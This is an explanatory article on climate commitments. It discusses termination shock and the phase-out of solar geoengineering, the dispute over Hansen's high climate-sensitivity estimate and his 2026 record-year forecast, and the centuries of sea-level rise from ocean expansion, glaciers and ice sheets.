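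### Whether a shock could be avoided

Parker and Irvine don't dispute that a full rebound would be very damaging, but they argue that most studies have simulated the worst case without examining how it would come about. A termination shock requires solar geoengineering that provides substantial cooling, stops suddenly and stays off for many months or longer, so avoiding any one of these conditions would prevent it.

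One estimate is that solar geoengineering providing up to about 0.4 °C of cooling could stop overnight without causing a shock. About half of the eventual response to a change in forcing occurs within ten years, so the extra warming would be about 0.2 °C in the first decade. The G2 results suggest a lower limit. With a timescale of 6.3 years, about 80% of the masked warming emerges within a decade, so masking as little as 0.25 °C would lead to the same extra 0.2 °C. Added to today's rate of warming, this would bring the total to 0.47 °C per decade, close to the peak rate in the RCP8.5 scenario.

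Some proposals would stay within this limit at first. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* examines a plan by Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner to halve the rate of warming over 15 years, with injections that start small and increase steadily. At the present rate of warming, the plan would mask about 0.2 °C after 15 years and 0.4 °C if it continued for another 15, so a small scheme can be stopped safely only if it does not continue for long.

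A larger shield would leave some time for a restart. If injections stopped, 92% of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a month, and half would remain after more than eight months. For a shield like the one in G2, combining this decline with the 6.3-year response gives about 0.02 °C of warming after six months and 0.07 °C after a year. The surface may warm faster at first, as it does in other simulations that Parker and Irvine cite. That would raise the one-year figure to 0.2 °C or slightly more. Either way, a restart within a few months would prevent most of the rebound. Other methods allow less time. Sea-salt particles sprayed into low clouds to brighten them last only days, so a restart would have to come within weeks.

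Spare aircraft in several countries would make a restart easier. Even one watt per square metre of cooling would take hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields, so it would be hard to disable them all in a physical attack, though a cyberattack might do so. Parker and Irvine assume a high cost of $50 billion for the equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run it. Even so, global economic output would have to fall by more than 90% before $50 billion exceeded 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

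### What the reply assumes about politics

The physical part of this argument is strong because it depends on how long particles and the upper ocean take to respond, which scientists know fairly well. The political part is weaker. In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon objects that governments might not restart geoengineering even if they could afford to. They could also have afforded to cut emissions much faster than they have.

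Spreading the system across many countries would help only if each part could work without the others. If one country made all the aircraft and another all the spraying equipment, an earthquake or attack in either could stop the whole programme. Parker and Irvine intend several complete systems to avoid this, but McKinnon expects such systems to set off an arms race. A state with its own fleet might sabotage a shared one to gain control of the world's temperature. That state would presumably want the cooling to continue, so sudden warming would follow only if its own plan also failed, which is plausible given governments' past miscalculations.

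McKinnon argues that when the possible losses are enormous and would fall on other people, decision-makers must not assume that cooperation will hold for decades or centuries. She does not claim to know that it would break down. Parker and Irvine acknowledge part of her argument, noting that societies sometimes neglect obvious precautions, such as the flood defences of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, and that fewer countries could maintain a backup if the technology proved more expensive or difficult than expected.

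They also argue that no country could end the shield alone, because any other capable country could keep it going. But a country might be able to cancel the cooling without persuading others to stop. In *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) describe two possible ways to do this: adding a warming influence to offset the shield, or neutralising the particles. They think this capability might deter a country from starting a shield on its own, but could also make international relations less stable.

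The same protection against a sudden stop could leave a poor country that blamed geoengineering for a drought with no way to end it, even if most of the world agreed. The other exception is a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or severe pandemic, that destroys every country's ability to continue geoengineering. The survivors would then face rapid warming as well.

### Ending the shield safely

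Unlike CO2 emissions, which cause harm as they continue, solar geoengineering causes harm when it stops, because the reflective particles mask warming to which greenhouse gases have already committed the planet. When that warming appears depends on how long people maintain the particles.

Parker and Irvine calculate that phasing out solar geoengineering over 50 years for each degree of cooling would limit the resulting warming to 0.2 °C per decade. At that pace, phasing out the 1.2 °C of cooling in G2 would take 60 years. Total warming would stay near 0.2 °C per decade only if CO2 emissions were already close to zero, since emissions at the 2026 level would roughly double it.

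Solar geoengineering would still be needed after CO2 emissions reached net zero. If ZEC is close to zero, the warming it hides would stop growing but would not fade for a long time. Ending geoengineering without letting the surface warm would require removing about 2,200 billion tonnes of CO2 for each degree hidden, equal to 51 years of emissions at the current rate. At 10 billion tonnes a year, that would take about 220 years. No one knows how likely a long interruption would be, but a chance of one in a thousand each year would add up to about 20% over 220 years, compared with 5% over 50 years. An interruption late in the process would do less damage, because less warming would still be hidden.

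## Ice-age climates, satellites and the dispute over high climate sensitivity

The higher the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the more warming is currently hidden by the ocean's delay and aerosol masking. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Since 2023, James Hansen has argued that ECS is between 4 and 5 °C. A value that high would roughly double the constant-concentration commitment but change the zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) much less.

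### Sensitivity from the last ice age

In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), Hansen, Sato and colleagues estimated the ECS by comparing the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, with the warm period that followed. The planet stayed cold for several thousand years, long enough for the deep ocean to adjust. Ocean heat uptake can therefore be left out of the heat balance, and the sensitivity is the temperature change divided by the forcing.

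Hansen had tried to estimate climate sensitivity from ice-age temperatures in the early 1980s, but the temperatures were unreliable. A reconstruction called CLIMAP inferred them from fossil plankton, assuming that each species had always lived in water of the same temperature. When Hansen's group put CLIMAP's ocean into a climate model, the planet lost 2.1 watts per square metre more than it absorbed, an imbalance that could not have lasted for thousands of years. They suspected that the plankton had partly adapted to the cold and that the real ocean had been colder. Ancient pollen and the snowlines of tropical mountains, which had been about a kilometre lower, also suggested a colder ocean.

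Newer reconstructions use the chemistry of ocean sediments instead. One gives a cooling of 7.0 °C. Another gives 6.1 °C, but it covers a longer period that includes some milder centuries. Noble gases dissolved in old groundwater, which record the temperature when the water sank into the soil, show that land at low and middle latitudes cooled by 5.8 °C. Hansen and colleagues settled on 7 °C for the whole planet.

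The forcing has two parts. The first is the increase in greenhouse gases after the ice age, recorded in air bubbles in Antarctic ice, which caused a forcing of 2.25 watts per square metre, 77% of it from CO2. The second is the darkening of the land surface as ice sheets melted, forests replaced tundra and the sea covered the continental shelves. Hansen and colleagues estimate this second forcing at 3.5 ± 1 watts per square metre. The ice sheets count as a forcing here because the definition of ECS holds them fixed.

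The sensitivity is then 7/(2.25 + 3.5), or 1.22 °C per watt per square metre. The previous ice age gives 7.5/5.5, or 1.36. Hansen and colleagues adopted 1.2 ± 0.3. They take the forcing from doubled CO2 as about 4 watts per square metre, so their ECS is 4.8 ± 1.2 °C.

### Why 10 °C is not a commitment

According to Hansen and colleagues, the greenhouse gases people had added by 2022 caused a forcing of 4.13 watts per square metre, slightly more than doubled CO2 would. At 1.2 °C per watt per square metre, that would eventually cause about 5 °C of warming. The paper's best-known figure is twice as high, 10 °C, because it also includes slow feedbacks, in which warming shrinks ice sheets, exposing darker ground, and makes the land and ocean release more greenhouse gases.

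The ice ages show how strong these feedbacks can be. If greenhouse gases are counted as the only forcing and the ice as part of the response, the same 7 °C of warming implies a sensitivity of 3.1 °C per watt per square metre instead of 1.2. The effect should be weaker now, because about two thirds of the ice-age ice has already melted. Hansen and colleagues used temperatures and CO2 levels over the past 66 million years to extend the estimate to warmer climates. They estimated that today's greenhouse gases would eventually cause 10 °C of warming, or 8 °C if today's aerosols also remained.

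Both figures assume that atmospheric concentrations stay constant until the ice sheets have responded. The paper's abstract states, "Equilibrium warming is not 'committed' warming", and adds that a rapid phase-out of greenhouse gas emissions would prevent most of the equilibrium warming. Citing 10 °C as the warming that past emissions have locked in therefore contradicts the paper.

The paper also estimates warming in the pipeline without the slow feedbacks. A net forcing of 3 watts per square metre, including aerosols, leads to 3.6 °C of warming, and the planet had already warmed by 1.2 °C, which leaves 2.4 °C. With the 2025 forcing and warming from Forster and colleagues, the remainder is about 2.3 °C, compared with about 1.1 °C for an ECS of 3 °C. These too are constant-concentration commitments, and Hansen and colleagues write that this warming "need not appear". They give the highest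 priority to cutting emissions, but think people will also have to alter the planet's energy balance in other ways.

### Objections to the ice-age estimate

Small changes to the inputs change the result substantially. The table shows the results for other input values, assuming 4 watts per square metre for doubled CO2 throughout.

| Inputs | Temperature change (°C) | Forcing (W/m²) | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
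| Hansen's central values | 7.0 | 5.75 | 4.9 |
| Surface forcing at the top of his range | 7.0 | 6.75 | 4.1 |
| Surface forcing at the bottom of his range | 7.0 | 4.75 | 5.9 |
| The smaller of the two recent temperature estimates | 6.1 | 5.75 | 4.2 |
| A cooling of 4.5 °C | 4.5 | 5.75 | 3.1 |

The last row uses a reconstruction that James Annan and colleagues published in 2022. Hansen responds to low estimates of this kind by arguing that fossil species are poor indicators of past temperature if they can adapt, so he gives more weight to chemical evidence. The surface forcing is harder to settle. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty range is "inherently subjective" because it depends mainly on this forcing.

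In 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues produced the most thorough competing assessment. For the ice age they assumed a cooling of about 5 °C and a forcing of a little over 8 watts per square metre, including the effect of airborne dust. Those inputs alone would give an ECS of about 2.4 °C. Hansen and colleagues leave dust out because they regard natural dust as part of the climate's response, as clouds are. They also point to models in which clouds shade much of the ice, so the ice cools the planet less than its brightness would suggest.

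Sherwood's team combined the ice-age evidence with studies of individual feedbacks and with the warming since the nineteenth century. They found a likely ECS of 2.6 to 4.1 °C. Hansen and colleagues object to both of the other lines of evidence. Doubled CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C without feedbacks, and feedbacks multiply this:

ECS = 1.2 °C / (1 − g)

Here g is the combined strength of the feedbacks. If g is 0.6, the ECS is 3 °C, and if g is 0.75, it is 4.8 °C. A modest error in the cloud feedback therefore changes the ECS a lot. In their view, the historical record is no better a guide to ECS, because nobody has measured how much aerosols have cooled the planet.

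They also find it implausible that Sherwood's ECS is only about 6% higher than the Sherwood team's own 150-year estimate. In nine climate models that ran for about 5,000 years, final warming was 30 to 80% greater than warming after 150 years. But this comparison exaggerates the problem. Sherwood's 150-year figure is an extrapolation from the first 150 years of a simulation to its eventual warming, so it already includes much of the later rise.

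A more serious objection concerns where the ice-age cooling was concentrated. In a 2024 study, Vincent Cooper and colleagues combined temperature reconstructions with atmospheric models. Ice sheets over North America and northern Europe concentrated the cooling at middle and high latitudes, where feedbacks amplify temperature changes more strongly. The planet therefore cooled more per watt of forcing during the ice age than it will warm per watt of CO2 forcing. After correcting for this pattern effect, Cooper's team estimated an ECS of 2.4 °C from the ice age alone, with a likely range of 1.7 to 3.5 °C. Adding other evidence raised the best estimate to 2.9 °C and narrowed the likely range to 2.4 to 3.5 °C.

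Hansen's 2023 paper only partly addresses Cooper's correction. It cites simulations in which the ECS changes little between today's climate and warmer ones, but these concern how warm the planet is, whereas the correction depends on where the cooling occurred. The two sides also disagree about how effectively the ice sheets cooled the planet. Hansen's argument about cloud cover means that each watt of ice-sheet forcing caused less cooling than a watt of CO2 forcing would, while Cooper's means that it caused more.

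The independent researcher Nic Lewis prefers a much lower value. In 2022 he reworked Sherwood's evidence with different statistical methods and some newer data, and got a median of about 2.2 °C. When Hansen's paper appeared, Michael Mann defended the mainstream range, arguing that such an unusual claim needed stronger evidence than the paper offered. The ice-age evidence alone still allows an ECS of 4.8 °C, but Cooper's correction makes it hard to treat that as the best estimate.

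### The argument from aerosols

Hansen has since relied more on recent warming. In 2025 his group attributed much of the sudden warming of 2023 and 2024 to the limit on sulphur in ship fuel, and concluded that the IPCC had underestimated both aerosol cooling and climate sensitivity. In *2026 On Track for Warmest Year* (2026), Hansen claims to have shown in four independent ways, with more than 99% confidence, that the ECS is 4 to 5 °C. This is a much stronger claim than that of the 2023 paper, whose range extended down to 3.6 °C.

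*Beware Media Hype. It's Not the El Nino!* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the aerosol argument in detail. Between 1970 and 2005, the forcing from greenhouse gases grew by about 0.45 watts per square metre per decade, and the planet warmed by 0.18 °C per decade. The IPCC's best estimate is that aerosol cooling changed little over that period, because the world burned roughly the same amount of sulphur each year. If so, the observed warming implies an ECS near 3 °C.

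But aerosol emissions shifted from the United States and Europe, where the air was already dirty, to Asia and shipping routes, where cleaner clouds respond more strongly. Hansen and colleagues cite a model in which this shift strengthened aerosol cooling by 0.5 watts per square metre. In that case, total forcing grew by only about 0.3 watts per square metre per decade. Getting the same warming from two thirds of the forcing requires a response about one and a half times as strong, which would raise an ECS of 3 °C to about 4.5 °C.

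After China cut its sulphur emissions and ships changed their fuel, the aerosol trend reversed. On these figures, total forcing now grows by about 0.6 watts per square metre per decade, twice its earlier rate, and warming accelerates. Hansen and colleagues suspect that climate modellers missed this because they assumed a steady aerosol effect and chose settings that reproduced past warming under that assumption, which favoured models with an ECS near 3 °C.

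The reasoning is consistent, but the key number comes from the aerosol simulation the team considers most realistic, and such simulations differ widely. Armour and Roe showed that past temperatures alone cannot determine how strong the aerosol cooling was, so both sides turn to satellite data.

### A darker planet

Hausfather (2026) reports in *State of the climate* that Earth's energy imbalance has risen from around 0.5 watts per square metre in the 2000s to around 1.25 over the past decade. The imbalance grew even though a warmer surface loses more heat, because the planet absorbed more sunlight. According to Hansen and colleagues, Earth's reflectivity began to fall markedly between 2010 and 2015, with strong increases in absorbed sunlight at middle latitudes.

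This darkening also helps explain the heat of 2023. Gavin Schmidt wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that the year had been about 0.2 °C warmer than expected, and that known influences did not explain the gap. Later that year, Helge Goessling and colleagues found that the planet's reflectivity had reached a record low in 2023, mainly because there was less low cloud over the northern middle latitudes and the tropics. They calculated that this could account for roughly the unexplained 0.2 °C.

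Low cloud could have declined because there were fewer aerosol particles in the air, because the sea was warmer, or because of natural variation. If the warmer sea caused the decline, the cloud feedback is strong and the ECS is high. If cleaner air caused it, the loss of cloud is an extra forcing, which can speed up warming even with a moderate ECS. This would support Hansen's case only indirectly, as evidence that aerosols used to cool the planet more than the IPCC thought. If natural variation caused it, the decline could reverse and would provide little evidence about the ECS.

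The satellite record gives firmer evidence against low sensitivities. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared it with climate models in 2025 and, according to Sanderson and colleagues, found that only models with an ECS above 2.5 °C reproduced the observed growth in the energy imbalance from 2001 to 2023. This counts against an estimate like Lewis's, but it is equally compatible with 3 °C and 4.5 °C. Hausfather has raised his estimate. In The Climate Brink's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026), he gives a central value of about 3.5 °C and notes that Hansen's value lies within the IPCC's very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

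### How fast the planet is warming

Hansen predicted in a 2023 paper that the rate of warming after 2010 would be at least 0.27 °C per decade, up from 0.18. Forster and colleagues now estimate the human-induced rate at 0.27. In 2026, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf found a higher rate, about 0.35 °C per decade since 2015, after statistically removing the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and solar variation.

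Other methods give a similar spread. In *The first month above 2C*, Hausfather (2026) fits a curve to monthly temperatures since 1970 and obtains a current warming rate of 0.34 °C per decade, compared with 0.28 °C over the past 30 years. The long-term average would reach 2 °C in about 2043 if warming continues at the higher rate, or in about 2047 at the lower rate.

Michael Mann, Nathan Lenssen and other scientists have expressed doubts about the acceleration, Lenssen in a post on RealClimate. Ten years is a short period for measuring a trend. The years since 2015 include three strong El Niños, and statistical corrections for them rely on each one warming the planet much as earlier ones did. A curve fitted to data that end in an exceptionally hot month will also bend upwards at the end. The longer records make some acceleration likely, and cleaner air provides a known cause, but the warming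 rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.27 and 0.35 °C per decade.

The ECS cannot be determined from faster warming alone, because total forcing has been growing faster and an ECS of 3 °C would also produce faster warming.

### Hansen's forecast for 2026

Hansen has tried to make the argument testable by publishing forecasts along with his reasons. In February 2026, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues suggested in *Another El Nino Already?* that even a moderately strong El Niño might make 2026 the warmest year on record, with 2027 warmer still. They attributed the expected heat mainly to high climate sensitivity and the recent growth in forcing, rather than to an exceptional El Niño. By June, they were predicting a record outright in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*.

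It was a bold forecast, because every month from January to June 2026 was cooler than the same month of 2024. The second half of 2026 had to be about 0.11 °C warmer on average than the second half of 2024, which was also very hot. In August, Hausfather's statistical model put the chance of a record at only 32%. But he was forecasting the average of six temperature datasets, while Hansen was forecasting NASA's, and the answer differs between them.

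| Dataset | Chance of a 2026 record, August forecast | Outlook in early November |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Earth | 66% | 97% |
| NASA GISTEMP | 65% | Likely |
| HadCRUT5 (United Kingdom) | 35% | Too close to call |
| NOAA (United States) | 24% | Too close to call |
| ERA5 (Europe) | 13% | Below 20% |
| JRA-3Q (Japan) | 9% | Too close to call |
| Average of all six | 32% | 67% |

The datasets show fairly similar temperatures for 2026 but differ over how warm 2024 was. 2024 was especially hot in the European and Japanese datasets, so 2026 would have to be warmer to exceed it there.

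In October 2026, the global temperature was further above average than in any other month since 1850, according to NOAA NCEI's *Monitoring Global Temperature and Precipitation in October 2026* (2026). Rohde (2026), in *October 2026 Temperature Update*, considered a record year almost certain. November then became the first month in ERA5 to exceed 2 °C above the 1850–1900 average. At 2.05 °C, according to preliminary data, it beat the previous record by 0.27 °C and brought 2026 level with 2024 in that dataset, at about 1.6 °C. Using data through October, Copernicus, the European programme behind ERA5, had given 2026 only a 20% chance of matching or passing 2024, as Down To Earth's *World records hottest October in 2026* (2026) reported.

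As of early December, Hansen's forecast therefore looks likely to be correct for the NASA record he chose, and it may be correct for most of the others. The annual figures will come out in January. He also made the prediction earlier than Hausfather, who had expected 1.41 °C for the year but by November expected 1.52 °C.

The reason he gave has held up less well. In July, Hansen and colleagues thought the new El Niño would have difficulty matching that of 1997–98, but it became the strongest on record. In October, the sea surface in the central tropical Pacific was 3.21 °C warmer than normal, more than at the peak of any earlier El Niño. About 84% of the rise in Hausfather's odds between March and the end of July came from stronger El Niño forecasts, and little came from the temperatures measured in the meantime.

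November was hotter than the peak of the 2015–16 El Niño because the long-term trend was higher and the spike above it was larger. Hausfather estimates that the trend had risen by 0.34 °C since early 2016, and that November was 0.59 °C above it, compared with 0.45 °C at the El Niño's peak. With a spike the size of the 2016 one, November would have been at about 1.9 °C.

Climate models generally did not project such a month so soon. GeekWeek's *Listopad pobił rekord. Ziemia osiągnęła temperaturę, której nie przewidywano* (2026) reported that Andrew Dessler checked 45 of them, and the median model first reached 2 °C for a month in 2034. This mismatch is only limited evidence against the models, because their El Niños occur at random times and few would happen to produce the strongest one on record in 2026.

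Temperatures in 2027 will not settle the dispute over climate sensitivity either, because Hansen and Hausfather both expect them to reach about 1.7 °C. Hansen expects this because he thinks climate sensitivity is high, while Hausfather extends the past trend and adds a strong El Niño. Hausfather expects the energy balance and the temperatures after El Niño to be more informative. If the planet cools little once the Pacific cools, and the energy imbalance stays large, Hansen's case will be stronger.

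### What a high sensitivity changes after emissions stop

A higher ECS means a lower realised warming fraction. Sanderson and colleagues calculated the effect on each commitment for a planet that has warmed by 1.7 °C when CO2 emissions stop, with a realised warming fraction of 0.6 and a slow ocean timescale of 440 years. Lowering the fraction by 0.1 adds about 0.5 °C to the warming at a fixed concentration, but only about 0.05 °C to the ZEC after 50 years and about 0.11 °C after 100 years. The abstract gives the change in the fraction as a 10 per cent reduction, but going from 0.6 to 0.5 is a reduction of about a sixth.

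The difference arises because the deep ocean responds slowly. With this timescale, about 11% of the delayed warming, or 0.05 °C of 0.5 °C, reaches the surface in 50 years. According to the abstract, the carbon cycle provides the buffering, but in the formula the cooling from carbon sinks doesn't depend on the realised warming fraction, so it doesn't reduce the extra 0.05 °C.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the warming that Hansen's sensitivity would imply. The preprint describes his 2023 paper as implying several tenths of a degree of further warming at fixed concentrations, far below the paper's own 2.4 °C. With the 2025 figures, raising the ECS from 3 to 4.8 °C adds about 1.2 °C to the constant-concentration commitment. If 11% of that arrived within 50 years, ZEC50 would be about 0.14 °C higher. At the current transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), this increase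 is equivalent to about 300 billion tonnes of CO2, more than twice the remaining budget for 1.5 °C.

The buffering would be weaker if the ocean released its delayed warming faster. The preprint's fitted models allow slow timescales from 60 to 2,230 years. With a timescale of 100 years, nearly 40% of the delayed warming would arrive in the first 50 years, so Hansen's extra 1.2 °C would add almost 0.5 °C to ZEC50. Such a short timescale is unlikely with a high ECS because a more sensitive climate takes longer to adjust, but the simulations are too short to determine the timescale precisely.

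A sudden change in the pattern of ocean warming could also warm the surface before the deep ocean has warmed. In the formula, the pattern effect fades gradually as the deep ocean warms. But if natural variation has produced part of the recent Pacific pattern, that part could disappear within a decade or two. If all the extra heat loss that Zhou and colleagues attributed to the pattern disappeared, the change would act like an added forcing of 0.63 watts per square metre. With a transient climate response of 1.6 °C, that would warm the surface by almost 0.3 °C within decades.

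The real models also differ in ZEC50 by more than the formula predicts from the realised warming fraction alone. The two with a positive ZEC50 have an average fraction of 0.57 and an average ECS of 4.4 °C, while the eight with a negative one average 0.74 and 2.8 °C. Under the formula, that difference in the fraction accounts for only about 0.09 °C, yet the ZEC50 of the British model UKESM is at least 0.36 °C above that of every model in the negative group. Models with a high ECS also tend to have other properties that raise ZEC, and changing one number at a time misses the combined effect. The calculation also leaves out the weakening of carbon sinks by extra warming.

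Aerosols make a larger difference, and the CO2-only ZEC excludes them. If aerosols have masked as much warming as Hansen thinks, the early jump in temperature after all emissions stop would be closer to the 0.9 °C of the earlier strong-aerosol case than to the central 0.4 °C. Stronger masking would also mean that each tonne of CO2 has caused more warming than the temperature record suggests, so the carbon budget would be smaller even if ZEC were zero.

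Long-run warming depends on how much CO2 remains in the air. If 40% of today's excess were left after several centuries, the concentration would be about 338 ppm. Even with Hansen's ECS, that concentration would eventually cause about 1.25 °C of warming if the ice sheets did not change, slightly less than people have already caused. If the ice sheets did respond and doubled the warming, as they roughly do in his estimate for today's gases, it would reach about 2.5 °C over thousands of years.

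## Sea-level rise after temperatures stop rising

If the zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) is near zero, the surface stops warming soon after CO2 emissions stop, but sea level keeps rising for centuries. Glaciers and ice sheets continue to melt because the planet stays warm, even though it gets no warmer, and the deep ocean keeps absorbing heat and expanding. *Stabilization of global temperature at 1.5°C and 2.0°C*, a 2018 study of coastal areas, found that when simulations held warming at either level, the ocean's temperature and acidity stabilized within a century, but sea level kept rising, though more slowly.

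### A simple rate law

Over periods of about a century, the speed of the rise depends on how warm the planet is. Grinsted and Christensen (2021), in *The transient sensitivity of sea level rise*, expressed this as a straight line:

rate of sea-level rise = S × (T − T₀)

T is the average temperature over the period, and T₀ is the balance temperature, at which sea level would neither rise nor fall. S is the extra rise per century for each degree of warming. Grinsted and Christensen used average temperatures and rates of sea-level rise in 1850–1900, 1900–1990 and 1993–2017 to estimate S at 0.40 metres per century per degree and T₀ at 0.70 °C below the 1986–2005 average, which is close to the pre-industrial temperature. The three points lie almost exactly on a straight line, but they are only weak evidence that the relationship is linear because there are so few of them.

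The simplified example below sets the balance temperature at the pre-industrial level and starts from 1.4 °C of warming, about where the world is now.

| Temperature path | Rise in the first century (m) | Rise in the second century (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.4 °C | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Climbs to 2.4 °C over a century, then stays there | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Falls to 0.7 °C over a century, then stays there | 0.42 | 0.28 |

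If warming stays at 1.4 °C, the sea rises by 5.6 millimetres every year for two centuries. The measured rate in 2023 was a little lower, at 4.5 millimetres, according to the review *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025). In the last row, even halving the warming slows the rise but does not stop it.

The rule becomes unreliable over longer periods. At a fixed temperature, sea-level rise should slow as glaciers run out of ice and the deep ocean comes into balance with the surface. But an ice sheet can lose ice faster as it retreats, without any further warming.

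### Expanding water and shrinking glaciers

Sea level depends on several stores of heat and ice that respond at very different speeds. The table combines the amounts of ice from Stokes and colleagues with approximate response times.

| Contribution | Possible rise | Time to respond | Effect of later cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | Roughly 0.5 to 0.8 m per °C | Decades near the surface, up to millennia at depth | Reverses slowly |
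| Mountain glaciers | 0.32 m | Decades to centuries | Glaciers can regrow |
| Greenland ice sheet | 7.4 m | Centuries to millennia | May not restore the ice once it has shrunk far enough |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 5.3 m | Centuries to millennia | May not restore the ice even at pre-industrial temperatures |
| East Antarctic ice sheet | 52.2 m | Mostly millennia | May not restore the parts that rest below sea level |

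The ocean heat uptake that delays surface warming also makes the water expand. In 2013 the IPCC put the eventual expansion at about 0.4 metres for each degree of surface warming. A conference abstract, *An Update on the Thermosteric Sea Level Rise Commitment to Global Warming*, reports values 21% and 98% higher in two groups of models. The deep ocean warms more in models whose Atlantic overturning circulation strengthens as the climate warms. At 1.4 °C of surface warming, the abstract's values imply an eventual rise of about 0.7 to 1.2 metres from expansion alone.

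Seawater's thermal expansion is very slow. In 2016, Clark, Shakun and colleagues simulated the next 10,000 years in *Consequences of twenty-first-century policy for multi-millennial climate and sea-level change*, using two intermediate-complexity climate models and separate land-ice models. After 1,280 PgC of emissions from 2000 onwards, expansion peaked at 1.1 metres about 2,300 years later and had fallen only to 0.8 metres by the end of the simulation.

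Mountain glaciers respond much sooner because they are small. In 2025 Harry Zekollari and colleagues used eight glacier models to calculate how much ice would eventually remain at different temperatures. Even if the climate stayed as it is now, glaciers outside the two ice sheets would lose 39% of their 2020 mass (range 15 to 55%) and raise sea level by about 11 centimetres. At 2.7 °C of warming they would lose about three quarters of that mass. These losses assume that the temperature never falls, so they are the glacier equivalent of a constant-concentration commitment.

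Glaciers can add only a small total to sea level, so they matter most in the next few decades. *The transient sea level response to external forcing in CMIP6 models* gives their contribution as 2.8 millimetres a year per degree of warming before 2050 and 0.7 afterwards, when much less ice will be left at low altitudes.

### Greenland's falling summit

Greenland loses ice through surface melting and when ice breaks off its glaciers into the sea. Surface melting lowers the ice sheet, and air is warmer at lower altitudes, so the surface melts faster and drops further. Once this feedback is strong enough, the ice sheet keeps shrinking without more warming. Restoring it would then take a colder climate than the one in which the melting began, because the lower surface would still be in warmer air.

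Estimates of this threshold have fallen from 3.1 °C to 1.6 °C and most recently 1.5 °C, according to Stokes and colleagues. They also cite signs that part of western Greenland may already be close to it. But the melting that follows is very slow. In Clark's simulations, the lowest emissions melted enough of Greenland to raise the sea by up to 4 metres over 10,000 years. Twice those emissions melted all of it in about 6,000 years, and four times those emissions in 2,500. That leaves time to act, and Stokes and colleagues cite simulations in which a quick return below 1.5 °C prevents the complete loss of the ice sheet.

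Greenland would lose some ice under the present climate even without this feedback. In 2022, Jason Box and colleagues estimated how much the ice sheet would have to shrink to come into balance with the climate of 2000–2019. They compared the area that gains snow over a year with the area needed to keep the ice sheet stable, and calculated that the loss would raise sea level by at least 27 centimetres. If the extreme melting of 2012 became normal, the rise would be 78 centimetres. Their method doesn't show when this loss would happen, and it assumes that the climate does not cool again.

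### Antarctic ice below sea level

Most of Antarctica is too cold for much surface melting, so the ocean is the main threat to the ice sheet. The sheet's edge floats on the sea as an ice shelf, which slows the ice behind it. Warm water that flows under the shelf thins it and causes the retreat of the grounding line, where the ice lifts off the seabed and begins to float.

In much of West Antarctica, the bed gets deeper inland, so a retreating grounding line moves into thicker ice. More ice then flows across it into the ocean, which causes further retreat. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability and have warned about it in West Antarctica since the 1970s. Large parts of East Antarctica also rest on beds of this shape, including Wilkes Land, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by almost 4 metres. Best estimates of the warming threshold are about 1.5 °C for West Antarctica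 and 2 to 3 °C for the parts of East Antarctica below sea level.

Researchers disagree about whether the instability has begun. Stokes and colleagues cite an analysis that found the present retreat is still reversible. But if today's climate continued, the retreat would eventually become irreversible and raise the sea by 2.7 to 3.5 metres over millennia. They also cite simulations in which some glaciers kept losing ice even when melting from below stopped completely, which would mean those glaciers had already passed their threshold.

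Ice-sheet retreat is much easier to start than to reverse. In one set of simulations, the West Antarctic ice sheet returned to its present size only after the planet had cooled to 1 °C below its pre-industrial temperature. Ice sheets can retreat within centuries or millennia but take tens of thousands of years to regrow.

### Past warm periods

Ancient shorelines and corals show how high the sea was when the planet was as warm as it is today or slightly warmer. Stokes and colleagues compare three such periods.

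| Period | Warming above pre-industrial (°C) | CO2 (ppm) | Peak sea level above today's (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Interglacial, about 125,000 years ago | About 1 | 287 | 2–9 |
| An earlier warm period, about 400,000 years ago | Perhaps 1–2 | 286 | 6–13 |
| Mid-Pliocene, about 3 million years ago | 2–5 | 350–450 | 10–20 |

This is strong evidence that about 1 °C of sustained warming can raise the sea by metres, but weaker evidence for how many, because even the Last Interglacial estimates have become less certain over the past decade. An earlier assessment put the peak at 6 to 9 metres, but two studies from the Bahamas suggest 1 to 4 metres, while deposits in northern Europe seem to require about 6 metres of sea-level rise from Antarctica alone. Slow movements of the Earth's mantle add to the uncertainty because they have raised or lowered old shorelines by metres.

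The Last Interglacial is an imperfect match for the present. Changes in the Earth's orbit caused its warmth. The global average was only about 1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, but the Arctic was 4 to 8 °C warmer, so the global figure understates the warming over the northern ice. Other differences suggest that the future rise could be larger. Greenland and Antarctica may have shrunk at different times, which would have limited peak sea level, whereas both are losing ice now. The warmth may also last longer this time. A warm period about 400,000 years ago had weaker summer sunshine than the Last Interglacial but probably higher seas, which researchers attribute to its greater length.

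The end of the last ice age shows the delay most directly. According to Clark and colleagues, CO2 and the global temperature had reached their new, higher levels by about 11,000 years ago, yet the sea rose another 45 metres over the next 8,000 years, an average of more than half a metre per century. The length of this delay is relevant to the future, but the size of the rise is a poor guide because much more ice was left to melt outside Greenland and Antarctica then.

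### The rise over 2,000 and 10,000 years

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC combined models with evidence from past climates to estimate ranges for the eventual sea-level rise at several levels of warming. It had low confidence in these ranges.

| Warming (°C) | Rise after 2,000 years (m) | Rise after 10,000 years (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| 2 | 2–6 | 8–13 |
| 3 | 4–10 | 10–24 |
| 4 | 12–16 | 19–33 |
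| 5 | 19–22 | 28–37 |

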